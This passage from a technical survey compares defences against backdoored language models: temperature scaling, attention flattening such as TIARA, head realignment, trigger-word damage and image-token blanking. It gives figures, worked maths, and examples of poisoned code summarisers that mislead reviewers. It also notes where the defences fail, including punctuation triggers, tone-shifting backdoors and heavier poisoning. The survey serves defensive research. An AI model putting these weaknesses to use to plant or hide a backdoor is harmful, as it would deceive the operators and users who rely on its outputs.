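They prefer mixing to tuning because unlearning results are very sensitive to training settings, and even intensive tuning often failed to restore retained knowledge to the level they wanted. Mixing also works the same way for every method and needs no new training. In their tests on two models and four methods, the scores changed smoothly and mostly in one direction as $\alpha$ changed.

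Extraction strength scores a model's knowledge of a text by how little of it the model needs to see before it completes the rest word for word. A higher score means a better memory. Before calibration, plain gradient ascent brought scores close to zero on the unwanted knowledge, but also on everything else, so the model was useless. In one experiment, Llama-2-7B had to forget 5% of a set of training texts. Its score on those texts was 0.77 before unlearning. After calibration, it was 0.70 with gradient ascent, which had removed almost nothing, and 0.11 with NPO.

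However, the methods were only loosely matched, since the model kept 94% of its original retention score with gradient ascent and 87% with NPO. That difference is unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between 0.70 and 0.11, but it could change which method looks better when their scores are closer.

The selection rule applies unchanged to backdoor defences: the researcher takes the strongest setting that keeps a stated share of the undefended model's clean accuracy. Mixing weights works only for repairs such as CROW or fine-pruning, which produce new weights that can be mixed with the originals. ONION and Defensive Demonstrations don't change the weights, so there is nothing to mix. Inference-time defences often have their own strength setting that serves the same purpose. In TIGS, for example, a strength of zero restores the original attention rows.

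Mixing can't replace tuning, even for repairs. When Wang, Han and colleagues stopped one of their better methods early, the calibrated model kept more of the wanted knowledge (0.79, up from 0.72) and less of the unwanted (0.02, down from 0.10). No mixture of the original and fully trained models had reached that point. Comparing repairs by mixing alone would therefore underrate any that work best with gentle training, so it is safest to tune each repair first and mix only to close the remaining gap in accuracy.

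Wang, Han and colleagues tested memorised text and not triggers, so it is unknown whether ASR would rise smoothly as the researcher mixes the backdoored weights back in. Li and Kim had to undo the MLP changes in at least 12 consecutive layers to stop a backdoor, which suggests that a model may need only part of the poisoned changes for the trigger to work. Mixing back a little of the poisoned model to recover a point of accuracy could therefore restore much of the attack. A researcher would notice this on the triggered test prompts, but an operator choosing $\alpha$ by clean accuracy would not.

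## What does temperature scaling do to a backdoored model?

A language model uses softmax in its attention heads to produce attention rows, and at its output to turn one score per vocabulary token into probabilities for the next token. The "temperature" setting that chatbot services offer acts at the output. Flattening attention rows uses the same arithmetic inside the heads, but it affects a backdoor very differently.

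### Scaling the output scores

If $z_j$ is the output score of token $j$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_m e^{z_m/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them.

Temperature scaling doesn't change a model's output under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely token. Dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change which score is highest, so the first token stays the same. Each later token also stays the same, because the model computes its scores from the same preceding text. ASR and clean accuracy are therefore identical at every temperature.

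Temperature matters only when the system picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Even then, the effect depends on how far the attacker's token leads. Suppose that only two tokens are in the running and the attacker's token has the higher score:

| Lead of the attacker's token | T = 1 | T = 1.2 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | 98.5% | 96.6% | 92.4% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 69.7% | 66.1% | 62.2% |

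With two candidates, no temperature can push the attacker's token below 50%. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so a high enough temperature can push it lower, but only by giving probability to tokens that make no sense in the sentence. This also lowers the probability of ordinary answers.

Most attacks need the model to produce a whole phrase, which gives sampling more chances to pick a wrong token. If every token of an 11-token phrase has a logit lead of 5, the model produces the full phrase 93% of the time at $T = 1$ and 84% of the time at $T = 1.2$. If the lead is only 1 for the first token and 5 after that, the figures are 68% and 60%.

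Backdoors seem to be weakest at the first token of the attacker's phrase. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes BAIT, a scanner that looks for this phrase by trying every vocabulary token as its start. Its designers prove, under specific assumptions about how the backdoor was trained, that once the first token is in place, the later ones keep a high expected probability and stay top-ranked. *ConfGuard* (2025) builds a detector on the same behaviour, counting consecutive output tokens with very high probability and stopping the answer when the run gets too long. Temperature scaling can do little to change the output once such a run has started.

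Sampling, like a random mixture of defences, helps an attacker who resends the prompt. An attack with a 60% chance of success per attempt has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

### Backdoored code summarisers at different temperatures

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, using three fairly small models that describe what Java code does. They fine-tuned each model on 10,000 examples, some of them poisoned. The trigger was a line that doesn't affect the program, such as an instruction to print an error message if 1 is less than 0. In each poisoned example, they replaced the correct description with a fixed sentence about safely loading data from the disk. A reviewer who relied on the model's description could then approve harmful code.

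Wang, Yang and colleagues ran the poisoned models at temperatures from 0 (greedy decoding) to 1.2. With 5 poisoned examples in the 10,000 (0.05%), a higher temperature lowered ASR for every model and trigger type. CodeT5's ASR nearly halved with two of the three trigger types. With 50 or 500 poisoned examples (0.5% and 5%), ASR stayed above 94% throughout and changed by less than one percentage point. They attribute this to the attacker's token scoring so far above the rest that sampling hardly ever picked anything else.

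Statistical tests showed that a higher temperature also lowered ASR at the 0.5% poisoning rate. The drop was consistent, but at less than one percentage point it was too small to be useful to a defender.

They also varied top-k sampling, in which the model draws only from the $k$ most likely tokens. At the 0.05% rate, about half of the fall in ASR between $k = 1$ and $k = 50$ occurred between $k = 1$ and $k = 2$. So usually only one or two tokens besides the attacker's had substantial probability, and the two-token table above represents a weak backdoor fairly well.

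Wang, Yang and colleagues recommend the highest temperature that suits the task as a simple precaution, but it helps only within a narrow range of poisoned examples. In nearly all their experiments, ASR rose from zero to more than 80% as the number of poisoned examples went from 3 to 9. Five examples fall in the middle of that rise, where the backdoor is only partly learned and the attacker's token is only slightly more probable than the alternatives. If the attacker adds a few dozen more, temperature barely weakens the backdoor, and an operator who didn't train the model can't tell whether its backdoor is weak enough for temperature to help.

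Their way of counting successes also favours the defence. An attack succeeded only if the whole output matched the attacker's sentence exactly. If sampling changed one word, the attack counted as a failure even when the summary still told the reviewer that the code loads data safely. Some of the measured protection may therefore be only rewording. They report no noticeable loss of summary quality at the higher temperatures, though they say they discuss quality only where it falls by more than 5%.

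At temperatures above 1.2, the loss of quality becomes obvious. The evidence comes from membership inference, a different attack that tries to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), temperatures of 1.1 to 1.2 reduced the attack's AUROC by less than 2%. A temperature of 1.5 reduced it by 8.8% and cut the share of training texts caught at a 1% false-positive rate by 39%, but the model's writing became repetitive and incoherent and wandered off topic. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a similarly small effect at the mild settings, where AUROC fell from 0.850 to 0.831. Both papers introduce the attack they test, so there was no reason to look for the defence's best case. The figures for membership inference don't carry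 over to backdoors, but the damage to the writing does, because it doesn't depend on the attack.

### Scaling attention scores

Scaling the scores inside the attention heads changes how much weight the model gives each earlier token. This changes the vectors passed to later layers and, in turn, the output scores, so a different token can score highest. Attention scaling can therefore stop a backdoor even under greedy decoding.

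Suppose that an operator multiplies every score in a row by a factor $w$ between 0 and 1, which is the same as using a temperature of $1/w$. Raising an original weight $a_j$ to the power $w$ gives $e^{w s_j}$ divided by something that is the same for every token in the row, and this common divisor disappears when the weights are rescaled to sum to one. So the new weights are

$$a'_j = \frac{e^{w s_j}}{\sum_m e^{w s_m}} = \frac{a_j^{\,w}}{\sum_m a_m^{\,w}}$$

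Multiplying the scores by $w$ is the same as raising each weight to the power $w$ and renormalising. In the earlier made-up row where the backdoor had raised the score of "cf", setting $w = 0.5$ takes the square root of each weight before renormalising, which lowers the weight of "cf" from 0.83 to 0.58 and raises that of "great" from 0.11 to 0.21.

In that row, "cf" still comes first. This is always so, because raising positive numbers to a positive power keeps them in the same order. What shrinks is the distance between them. For any two tokens $u$ and $v$,

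$$\log\frac{a'_u}{a'_v} = w \log\frac{a_u}{a_v}$$

If one token has 100 times the weight of another at $w = 1$, it has only 10 times the weight at $w = 0.5$ and about 2.5 times at $w = 0.2$. At $w = 0$ all the weights are equal, so the head outputs a plain average over every token it can attend to.

Entropy measures how spread out a row is. It is defined as $H = -\sum_j a_j \log a_j$, which is zero when one token has all the weight and $\log N$ when $N$ tokens share it equally. For the scaled row it works out as

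$$H(w) = \log \sum_m e^{w s_m} - w \sum_j a'_j s_j$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to $w$ is the average score under the scaled weights, $\sum_j a'_j s_j$. Differentiating the second term produces the same average with a minus sign, plus a term for the change in the weights. The averages cancel and leave

$$\frac{dH}{dw} = -w \,\mathrm{Var}_{a'}(s)$$

where the variance is that of the scores under the scaled weights. A variance can't be negative, so lowering $w$ always raises the entropy, unless all the scores were equal to begin with.

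Fan and colleagues prove these properties for the smoothing step in their own defence, and they add a reason for choosing this form of smoothing over others. Suppose that a defender wants a new row $q$ that stays close to the old one but has higher entropy, and settles the balance with a number $\lambda$ by minimising

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, a) - \lambda H(q)$$

This expands to $(1+\lambda)\sum_j q_j \log q_j - \sum_j q_j \log a_j$. Setting the derivative to zero, while requiring the weights to sum to one, gives $q_j \propto a_j^{1/(1+\lambda)}$. This is power smoothing with $w = 1/(1+\lambda)$, so a factor of 0.2 corresponds to $\lambda = 4$. The defender doesn't need a template of a clean row, because the smoothing starts from the row itself. But "close" refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two rows of weights, and a row that changes little by that measure can still lose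 the weight it put on the one word the answer depended on.

### How a trigger's lead shows up in a row

A trigger that wins a head's attention by a wide margin has to leave a row with very low entropy. Fan and colleagues prove a bound on it. Let $\Delta$ be the trigger's lead, the difference between its score and the next highest in a row of $N$ tokens. If $\Delta$ is at least 1, then

$$H \le (N-1)\,e^{-\Delta}(\Delta + 1)$$

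To see why, let $x_j$ be the amount by which token $j$'s score falls short of the trigger's, and let $S$ be the sum of $e^{-x_j}$ over all the tokens except the trigger. The entropy can be rewritten as

$$H = \log(1+S) + \sum_{j \ne \text{trigger}} a_j x_j$$

Every $x_j$ is at least $\Delta$, so $S$ is at most $(N-1)e^{-\Delta}$, and $\log(1+S)$ is at most $S$. In the remaining sum, $a_j$ is at most $e^{-x_j}$, and $x e^{-x}$ decreases for $x > 1$, so each term is at most $\Delta e^{-\Delta}$. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

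In a row of ten tokens where the trigger leads by 8, the bound is 0.0272 and the entropy is 0.0271. The maximum entropy, when all ten weights are equal, is 2.3. For a lead of 2 the bound is 3.7, which is above the maximum and so doesn't constrain the entropy. The bound also grows in proportion to the length of the row. A lead of 8 gives a trigger 99.7% of the weight among ten tokens but only 75% among a thousand, so a backdoor needs a bigger lead to dominate a head in a long prompt.

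A strong trigger produces a low-entropy attention row, but not every such row contains a trigger. Fan and colleagues point out that healthy models often concentrate attention on the first token of the input or on punctuation, where it does no harm.

### One factor for every row

Uniform attention scaling applies the same $w$ to every row in every head, whether or not the row looks suspicious. Two made-up rows of ten tokens illustrate the effect. In the first, from a triggered prompt, the trigger's score before the softmax is 8 higher than those of the other nine tokens, which are all equal. In the second, from an ordinary prompt, a head attends from a verb back to a useful word, such as its subject, which scores 2 higher than nine equal tokens. If attention were spread evenly, each token would get 0.1.

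| Factor $w$ | Weight on the trigger | Weight on the useful word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no scaling) | 0.997 | 0.451 |
| 0.8 | 0.985 | 0.355 |
| 0.5 | 0.858 | 0.232 |
| 0.2 | 0.355 | 0.142 |
| 0.1 | 0.198 | 0.119 |

At $w = 0.5$, the trigger still has 86% of the weight in its row, while the useful word has lost about half of its weight. The useful word has lost 62% of its advantage over the equal share, and the trigger only 15%. At $w = 0.2$, the trigger is down to about a third of the row, but the useful word's weight is 0.142, barely above that of the tokens that originally had little weight.

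The ordinary row suffers first because of the shape of the softmax. In rows like these, where one token leads and the others are equal, the leader's weight $p$ changes with $w$ at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dw} = p\,(1-p)\,\Delta$$

At $w = 1$ this is 0.50 for the useful word and 0.024 for the trigger, so the first small step of flattening takes about 20 times as much weight from the useful word. The trigger's lead is so wide that its weight barely moves until flattening has removed most of that lead. Bringing the trigger down to half of the weight in its row takes a factor of about 0.27, which leaves the useful word with 0.16. If the defence could flatten only the trigger's row, the useful word would keep its 0.451, which is the idea behind gated smoothing.

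Fan and colleagues ran into this trade-off when they tried global smoothing and found the loss of utility unacceptable. The size of the loss in a real model depends on how many ordinary attention rows are concentrated and how much the answer relies on them. Flattening barely affects a head that already spreads its attention almost evenly, but a head that copies a number from the question into a calculation has to attend to that number and not to its neighbours. A model solving a mathematics problem probably needs many such heads. The rest of the network was also trained with the original attention weights, and each layer takes the output of the layers below it as input, so small distortions can add up over 32 layers.

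Flattening doesn't restore the row that a clean model would have had, either. Suppose a row of ten tokens contains both the trigger and the useful word, with leads of 8 and 2 over the other eight tokens. Without scaling, the trigger has 99.5% of the weight and the useful word 0.2%. At $w = 0.2$ the trigger has 34%, the useful word 10% and every other token 7%. If the trigger had been an ordinary token, the useful word would have had about 45% without scaling. So the backdoor may fail because the trigger has too little weight, but the model then answers with its weight spread more evenly over the prompt than a clean model's would be.

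Temperature scaling causes a further loss because it also flattens the harmless concentration of attention on first tokens. A row in which the first token leads by 8 has the same weights as the trigger's row in the table, so a uniform factor flattens both equally. As far as anyone can tell, heads use these first-token rows to attend to almost nothing in particular, and flattening them mixes in words that would otherwise have been given almost no weight.

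The effect of $w$ also depends on row length. At $w = 0.5$, a useful word with 50% of the weight drops to 25% in a row of ten but to 3% in a row of a thousand, because flattening raises the weight of each of the 999 other words. The trigger's weight falls from 99.7% to 86% in the short row and from 75% to 5% in the long one. Real scores won't be this tidy, but an operator who picks $w$ on short arithmetic questions should expect the same factor to weaken both the trigger and useful words much more on a long document.

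### Backdoors that attention scaling may not reach

All of this assumes that the trigger works by attracting attention. Li and Kim found that their backdoor still worked after they undid the changes poisoning had made to attention, which suggests that much of the mechanism lies elsewhere. *LLM Forensics* (2026) adds evidence from backdoors that make a model switch to another language. It uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal vectors into separate features, to find features that respond to the trigger. Features in the attention and MLP outputs identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching them off rarely stopped the language change. Switching off features in the residual stream, the running vector that every layer adds to, could stop it.

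That doesn't rule out attention scaling for such backdoors. Removing a few features from an attention output is a much narrower change than flattening every row, and only attention can carry the trigger's signal to the position where the model writes the answer. But a concentrated row can show where the trigger is even if a defender can't disable the backdoor there. If a small amount of signal is enough to set off the later layers, reducing the trigger to a third of the attention in a row may not stop the attack.

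### What uniform scaling needs

Uniform scaling is blunt, but it is about the simplest defence an operator can run. The attention formula already divides every score by a constant, so changing $w$ only changes that constant. The operator can shrink the vectors that produce the scores and then call the same fast attention routine. Fan and colleagues attribute their own method's 12.9% delay to work done outside such routines, and uniform scaling avoids nearly all of that work. *Attention Slipping* (2025) reports that its defence, which also sets a single attention temperature for each model, has the same inference time as no defence.

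That paper adjusts attention temperature in the opposite direction. It defends against jailbreaks by sharpening attention, with temperatures such as 0.2 and 0.4, whereas a backdoor defence would flatten it. It also chooses the temperature for each model by trading ASR against the quality of ordinary answers. An operator who worries about both kinds of attack can't sharpen and flatten attention at the same time, and flattening it to weaken a backdoor might make some jailbreaks easier. None of these experiments tested that combination.

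Uniform scaling needs no screening rule either, so it has no threshold that a harmless prompt could cross by accident and no suspicion score that could miss a trigger. An operator only has to choose $w$, and can do so with clean prompts alone. Uniform scaling is also a good baseline for matched comparisons, because changing this one setting moves the model smoothly from undefended at $w = 1$ to ruined near zero.

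## How does selective intervention on attention work?

Flattening every attention row by the same factor takes weight from useful words long before it weakens a trigger's influence. A selective defence flattens only the rows that a trigger may dominate. TIARA, from Fan and colleagues, does this in a chosen subset of layers while the model processes the prompt. It scores every row in those layers, sets a flattening strength for each one, and replaces the row before the attention head uses it. The scores depend only on the attention weights for the current prompt, so the operator doesn't need to know the trigger.

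The formulas below come from the first version of the preprint. The revised version follows the same steps, although some of its scores seem to be on a different scale.

### Scoring a row

Healthy heads also concentrate on first tokens and punctuation, so TIARA ignores special markers and tokens that contain only spaces or punctuation when it scores a row. It treats all other tokens, including fragments of words, as content.

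Let $a_j$ be the weight that the row gives to token $j$, and let $C$ be the set of content tokens in the row. Their total weight is the content mass $m$, and dividing by it gives weights that sum to one over the content tokens alone:

$$m = \sum_{j \in C} a_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{a_j}{m} \quad (j \in C)$$

The row's score is the gap between the highest entropy that these weights could have and the entropy they do have. With $|C|$ standing for the number of content tokens,

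$$c = \log|C| - H, \qquad H = -\sum_{j \in C} p_j \log p_j$$

The score is zero if the row spreads its content weight evenly and $\log|C|$ if one token has all of it.

Subtracting the entropy from $\log|C|$ corrects for the position of the row. A token near the start of the prompt may have only two content tokens to attend to. Even if it splits its attention evenly between them, the entropy is only 0.69, which would look suspiciously low beside a row of a hundred tokens, but the score is correctly zero.

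The correction works less well for long prompts. Suppose a row gives half of its content weight to one token and spreads the rest evenly. It scores 0.51 with ten content tokens and 2.76 with a thousand. A threshold of 1.5 would therefore flag only the longer row, even though the head splits its weight the same way in both.

### Setting the strength

A trigger usually affects only a few rows in a head, so TIARA summarises the head by the average of its $k$ highest row scores, which Fan and colleagues call the tail risk:

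$$R = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} c_i$$

Averaging over all rows would hide the trigger. Suppose five rows in a 100-token prompt score 2.3 and the other 95 score 0.4. The average of all rows is 0.5, barely above the 0.4 of a head with no unusual rows, while the average of the top five is 2.3.

TIARA then compares the head with the others in its layer. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $R$ over those heads, the relative score is $Z = (R - \mu)/\sigma$. Both scores feed into a head gate, a number between 0 and 1:

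$$g_{\text{head}} = 1 - S\big(\eta_h(\tau_h - Z)\big)\, S\big(\eta_R(\tau_R - R)\big), \qquad S(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\tau_h$ and $\tau_R$ are thresholds, and $\eta_h$ and $\eta_R$ set how abruptly the gate opens around them. Each $S$ term is close to 1 when its score is well below its threshold, so the gate stays shut only if both scores are low.

Each score compensates for the other's weaknesses. In a layer of 32 heads, if one head has a high $R$ and the others share the same low value, that head's $Z$ is $\sqrt{31}$, or about 5.6, so it stands out clearly. If a strong trigger captures half of the heads, each of those has a $Z$ of only 1, so the gate has to open based on $R$.

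Each row also has a gate of its own, which depends on its score $c$. The product of the two gates and a maximum strength $\beta$ gives the flattening strength for the row:

$$g_{\text{row}} = S\big(\eta_c(c - \tau_c)\big), \qquad \lambda = \beta\, g_{\text{head}}\, g_{\text{row}}$$

TIARA multiplies the row gate by the head gate, so it flattens a row strongly only if both the row and its head look suspicious. The row gate protects the ordinary rows of a captured head. The head gate partly protects an isolated sharp row in an ordinary head, because it uses the average of the head's top five rows, which one row raises by only a fifth of its excess.

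### Flattening and rebuilding the row

TIARA applies power smoothing to the content tokens only, with a factor $w$ that depends on the strength:

$$w = \frac{1}{1+\gamma_c \lambda}, \qquad q_j = \frac{p_j^{\,w}}{\sum_{i \in C} p_i^{\,w}} \quad (j \in C)$$

The gain $\gamma_c$ converts strength into flattening. At $\lambda = 0$ the factor is 1 and nothing changes.

TIARA also moves weight from structural tokens to content tokens. It multiplies every structural weight by a factor $v$, which is smaller than $w$ because its gain $\gamma_r$ is larger, and hands the freed weight to the content tokens. Their new total is $\rho$, and the rebuilt row is $a'$:

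$$v = \frac{1}{1+\gamma_r \lambda}, \qquad \rho = 1 - v(1-m), \qquad a'_j = \begin{cases} \rho\, q_j & j \in C \\ v\, a_j & j \notin C \end{cases}$$

The content part sums to $\rho$ and the structural part to $v(1-m)$, which is $1-\rho$, so the row still sums to one. Fan and colleagues prove that no other row with the same content weights is closer to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence. With the content weights fixed, only the division of the structural weight can vary, and keeping its original proportions changes the row least.

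They justify this step by pointing to triggers at the start of the prompt that attract attention just as a harmless first token does. Shrinking the structural weights weakens any signal that reaches the head through tokens the content step skips.

This step can also increase the trigger's weight. For example, if the trigger has 99.7% of the content weight in a row, but the content tokens together have only 10% of the row, the trigger starts with 10% of the total. With $\lambda = 7.9$, $\gamma_c = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = 1$, the smoothing cuts its share of the content weight to 36%, but the content mass rises from 10% to 90%, so the trigger ends up with 32% of the row. By these formulas, its weight rises whenever the content tokens start with less than about a third of the row. Such rows evidently don't defeat the defence, since TIARA lowers the average ASR to 11.5%, but they may help some attacks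 succeed.

TIARA is also weak against triggers made of punctuation, such as an exclamation mark in place of a full stop. If the exclamation mark took nearly all the attention weight in a row and the rest was spread evenly, the content score would be near zero and TIARA would not change the row.

### The ten-token rows again

The two made-up rows from the discussion of uniform scaling show what the gate adds. In one, the trigger scores 8 higher than nine equally scored tokens, and in the other, a useful word scores 2 higher. All ten tokens are content, so no weight moves to or from structural tokens. The illustrative settings are a head gate of 1, a maximum strength $\beta$ of 8, a row threshold $\tau_c$ of 1.5, a steepness $\eta_c$ of 6 and a gain $\gamma_c$ of 0.5.

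| | Trigger's row | Useful word's row |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy $H$ | 0.027 | 1.895 |
| Row score, $\log 10 - H$ | 2.276 | 0.408 |
| Row gate | 0.991 | 0.001 |
| Strength $\lambda$ | 7.92 | 0.01 |
| Factor $w$ | 0.202 | 0.994 |
| Weight on the leading token, before | 0.997 | 0.451 |
| Weight on the leading token, after | 0.358 | 0.448 |

Uniform scaling with a factor of 0.2 cuts the trigger's weight by the same amount, to 0.355, but leaves the useful word with a weight of 0.142. With the gate, the useful word keeps almost all of its weight.

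The head gate is set to 1 here, which is the worst case for the useful word. If that word's head looked ordinary, the strength would be even lower.

### Harmless rows that look like a trigger's

TIARA can't distinguish a row concentrated on a trigger from one concentrated on a useful word. A head may need to put 99.7% of its weight on the number 48 to solve a word problem, and that row has the same score as the trigger's row in the table. If the head gate is open, the weight on 48 also falls to 35.8%, and the head passes on mostly irrelevant words.

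Less extreme rows also suffer. The next table uses the same settings and ten tokens, with one harmless word in the lead:

| Lead of the harmless word | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 45% |
| 3 | 69% | 58% |
| 4 | 86% | 26% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 36% |

The damage rises sharply once a row passes the threshold. The word that started with 86% of the attention ends up with less than the word that started with 99.7%, because the gate is already well over half open for the first word and its initial lead was smaller. Raising the threshold would spare more harmless rows, but the defence would also miss triggers with a moderate lead.

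The head gate prevents intervention on such a row only if the rest of its head looks normal. A head that copies exact words or numbers from earlier in the prompt will produce many sharp but harmless rows, so its tail risk will be high. TIARA's main protection against this is the choice of layers and thresholds, which the operator calibrates on clean prompts.

### Does the score track a working backdoor?

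Fan and colleagues tested the signal on the GSM8K mathematics problems with Llama-3-8B and four attacks. For each prompt they took the highest tail risk of any head in the treated layers. The median was 1.52 for ordinary prompts, 2.09 for triggered prompts where the attack failed and 6.91 for those where it succeeded.

The AUROC for telling successful attacks from failed ones was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.89 to 0.93. Across the three model families in the study, it was 0.91, 0.84 and 0.88.

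Comparing successful attacks with failed ones is a good test because the trigger is present in both, so a score that only reacted to an odd word would be equally high for both. The result suggests that attention concentrates when the backdoor activates, but it can't show that this concentration causes the attacker's answer.

An AUROC of 0.91 also means that the scores of successful and failed attacks overlap considerably. If both groups' scores followed normal distributions with the same variance, their means would be about 1.9 standard deviations apart, and a threshold that flagged 5% of the failed attacks would flag only 60% of the successful ones. Operators care more about telling successful attacks from ordinary prompts, and this is probably easier because ordinary prompts have a lower median score. TIARA also doesn't depend on a single cut-off for the whole prompt, since it sets a strength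 for each row.

The reported scores don't fit the first version's formulas. A row's score can't exceed the logarithm of its number of content tokens, so a tail risk of 6.91 requires about 1,000 content tokens if the logarithm is natural. GSM8K questions are usually a few sentences long, so either the prompts also contained long worked examples or the revised version uses another scale. The revised version also reports a relative score of 12.42 for a backdoor in Llama-3-8B. That model has 32 heads per layer, so the formula above can't exceed 5.6. Thresholds from one version are therefore unreliable with formulas from the other. The AUROC doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

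### How much do ordinary rows change?

To measure how far TIARA alters a row, Fan and colleagues use the total variation distance,

$$d = \frac{1}{2} \sum_j |a'_j - a_j|$$

which is the share of the row's weight that moves to other tokens. In the ten-token example it is 0.64 for the trigger's row and 0.003 for the useful word's row. They summarise each prompt by the 99th percentile of $d$, meaning the value that 99% of its rows stay below.

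The median of this figure was 0.018 for clean prompts and 0.241 for successful attacks. Clean prompts from the other two datasets, UltraChat and HH-RLHF, had similar medians, no higher than 0.024. Between 3.3% and 7.1% of clean prompts had a figure above 0.05.

In a typical clean prompt, at least 99% of the rows lose less than about 2% of their weight to other tokens. But the 99th percentile doesn't measure how much the other 1% change, and those rows may cause the harm. A 100-token prompt has 3,200 rows in one layer with 32 heads, and TIARA could flatten 32 of them completely without affecting the 99th percentile. If one of those rows carried a number needed for a calculation, the answer could be wrong. This would explain how TIARA can barely change nearly all rows and still lower average GSM8K accuracy from 85.4% to 82.3%.

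### Selecting whole heads

Two other defences treat the attention head as the unit to repair. Both change the model's weights.

*Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that Fan and colleagues call HeadAlign, which looks for heads whose attention patterns are too similar. Different heads normally attend to different things, but a trigger can make several heads' patterns nearly identical. Jin and colleagues compared pairs of heads in backdoored Llama 2 models by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns. With a rare-word trigger, the 99th percentile over all pairs was 0.915 on clean inputs and 0.992 on triggered ones. With a trigger based on sentence structure, it rose from 0.885 to 0.972, so the signal doesn't depend on a rare word.

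HeadAlign gives each head $h$ a safety score, where $A_h$ is its attention pattern, $G_h$ measures how strongly its output affects the model's error, and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1:

$$\text{safety}_h = 1 - \left[\alpha \max_{j \ne h} \cos(A_h, A_j) + (1-\alpha) \frac{G_h}{\max_j G_j}\right]$$

It then trains the low-scoring heads to imitate the average attention pattern of the high-scoring ones. Finally, it fine-tunes the model on clean examples, with a learning rate 40 times lower for the suspicious heads, so that the backdoor doesn't return.

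PURE modifies attention from the summary token that BERT-like models place at the start of each input. It removes heads in which this attention varies little across clean inputs, evens out the attention of the remaining heads and then fine-tunes the model on clean data. It suits single-word triggers, because those concentrate attention on one token. Jin and colleagues found it weaker against triggers spread over a sentence.

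The table below averages the paper's ten classification tests on Llama-2-7B (two tasks and five attacks). The middle rows apply only one part of HeadAlign.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 82.9% |
| Aligning heads, no fine-tuning | 79.0% | 28.2% |
| Fine-tuning, no alignment | 82.4% | 53.1% |
| HeadAlign (both) | 82.1% | 24.0% |
| PURE | 79.8% | 38.4% |

Alignment accounts for most of the reduction in attack success but lowers clean accuracy by 3.5 points. The loss is unsurprising because the safety score penalises influential heads, including those that matter most to ordinary answers. Fine-tuning recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy, but an operator who couldn't fine-tune would have to accept the full drop.

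HeadAlign did worse when the attack changed the tone of a response. On Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, it left an ASR of 17% to 26% for backdoors that steer sentiment and 9% to 15% for those that trigger refusals. Jin and colleagues suggest that a change of tone spreads over the whole response without concentrating attention anywhere. If so, such backdoors should also be harder for TIARA to detect.

The method also cannot act until it receives a triggered input. It monitors the similarity between heads, and when an input makes this similarity unusually high, it uses that input to select the heads to treat.

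PURE's results depend heavily on the model. *Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2025) tested it on film reviews with three rare-word attacks. PURE left an ASR of 15% to 44% on BERT and 58% to 99% on DistilBERT, a smaller version of the same model. These figures and those of Jin and colleagues come from designers of rival methods, who had less reason to tune PURE well.

### Selecting words or patches of an image

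X-GRAAD, the defence that Das and colleagues propose, uses attention to find the trigger word and then damages the word instead of the attention. For each token $t$, let $A_t$ be the total attention it receives from all tokens, averaged over every head, and $G_t$ the sensitivity of the model's prediction to that token, which a gradient calculation provides. With bars for the averages over the input, the token's score is

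$$(A_t - \bar{A}) \times \frac{G_t}{\bar{G}}$$

A trigger tends to both attract unusual attention and affect the prediction, whereas a comma may only attract attention and a telling adjective may only affect the prediction. If the highest word score in an input exceeds the 95th percentile for clean inputs, X-GRAAD misspells that word by changing one or two characters before the model processes the input.

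Against a clean-label backdoor in BERT, X-GRAAD cut the ASR from 100% to 1.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 93% to 91.5%. The model also answered 91% of the triggered reviews correctly, up from 47.6%. X-GRAAD worked against three-word triggers too. When the trigger was "a crimson echo", the model relied mainly on "crimson", and damaging that word cut the ASR from 100% to 5.8%.

In those tests with longer triggers, clean accuracy fell by 0.9 to 1.4 points. If X-GRAAD flagged 5% of clean reviews, as its threshold implies, accuracy on those reviews must have fallen by 18 to 28 points. As with ONION, when a defence damages the most influential word in a short review, few other words remain to classify it by.

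The method fails on some models. ALBERT reuses one attention block at every layer, which narrows the spread of scores, so Das and colleagues lowered the threshold to the 65th percentile. This flags about a third of clean inputs. Under one attack on film reviews, accuracy was 81.5%, compared with 92.4% for ONION, and the ASR was still 20.1%. On DeBERTa, one attack on news classification still succeeded 48.5% of the time.

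*PurMM* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) defends models that answer questions about pictures, which offer a similar target. The main trigger it defends against is a small black square in the middle of the image. The model turns an image into a grid of tokens, and the tokens covering the trigger attract far more attention than the rest, especially in the deeper layers.

PurMM computes the average attention that each image token receives in each layer, groups the tokens into clusters and marks the cluster with the highest average. From the marked tokens, it selects only those that lie in or next to a spot marked in the deeper half of the model. It then replaces the selected tokens with zeros and has the model generate the answer again.

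On a set of science questions, selective intervention cut the ASR of a backdoored LLaVA model from 99.6% to 0.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 87.3% to 84.6%. The defended model answered 83.9% of the triggered questions correctly. Blanking a random 20% of image tokens gave a similar clean accuracy of 84.4% but left the ASR at 99.2%, so almost all of the drop in ASR comes from choosing the right tokens.

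PurMM can remove tokens even from clean images, because some cluster always has the highest average and there is no threshold it must exceed. The loss of clean accuracy was larger on InternVL, where accuracy on the science questions fell from 97.9% to 90.3% and the ASR fell to 8.5%. On a set of questions about diagrams, the ASR remained at 31.5%.

### Selecting neurons

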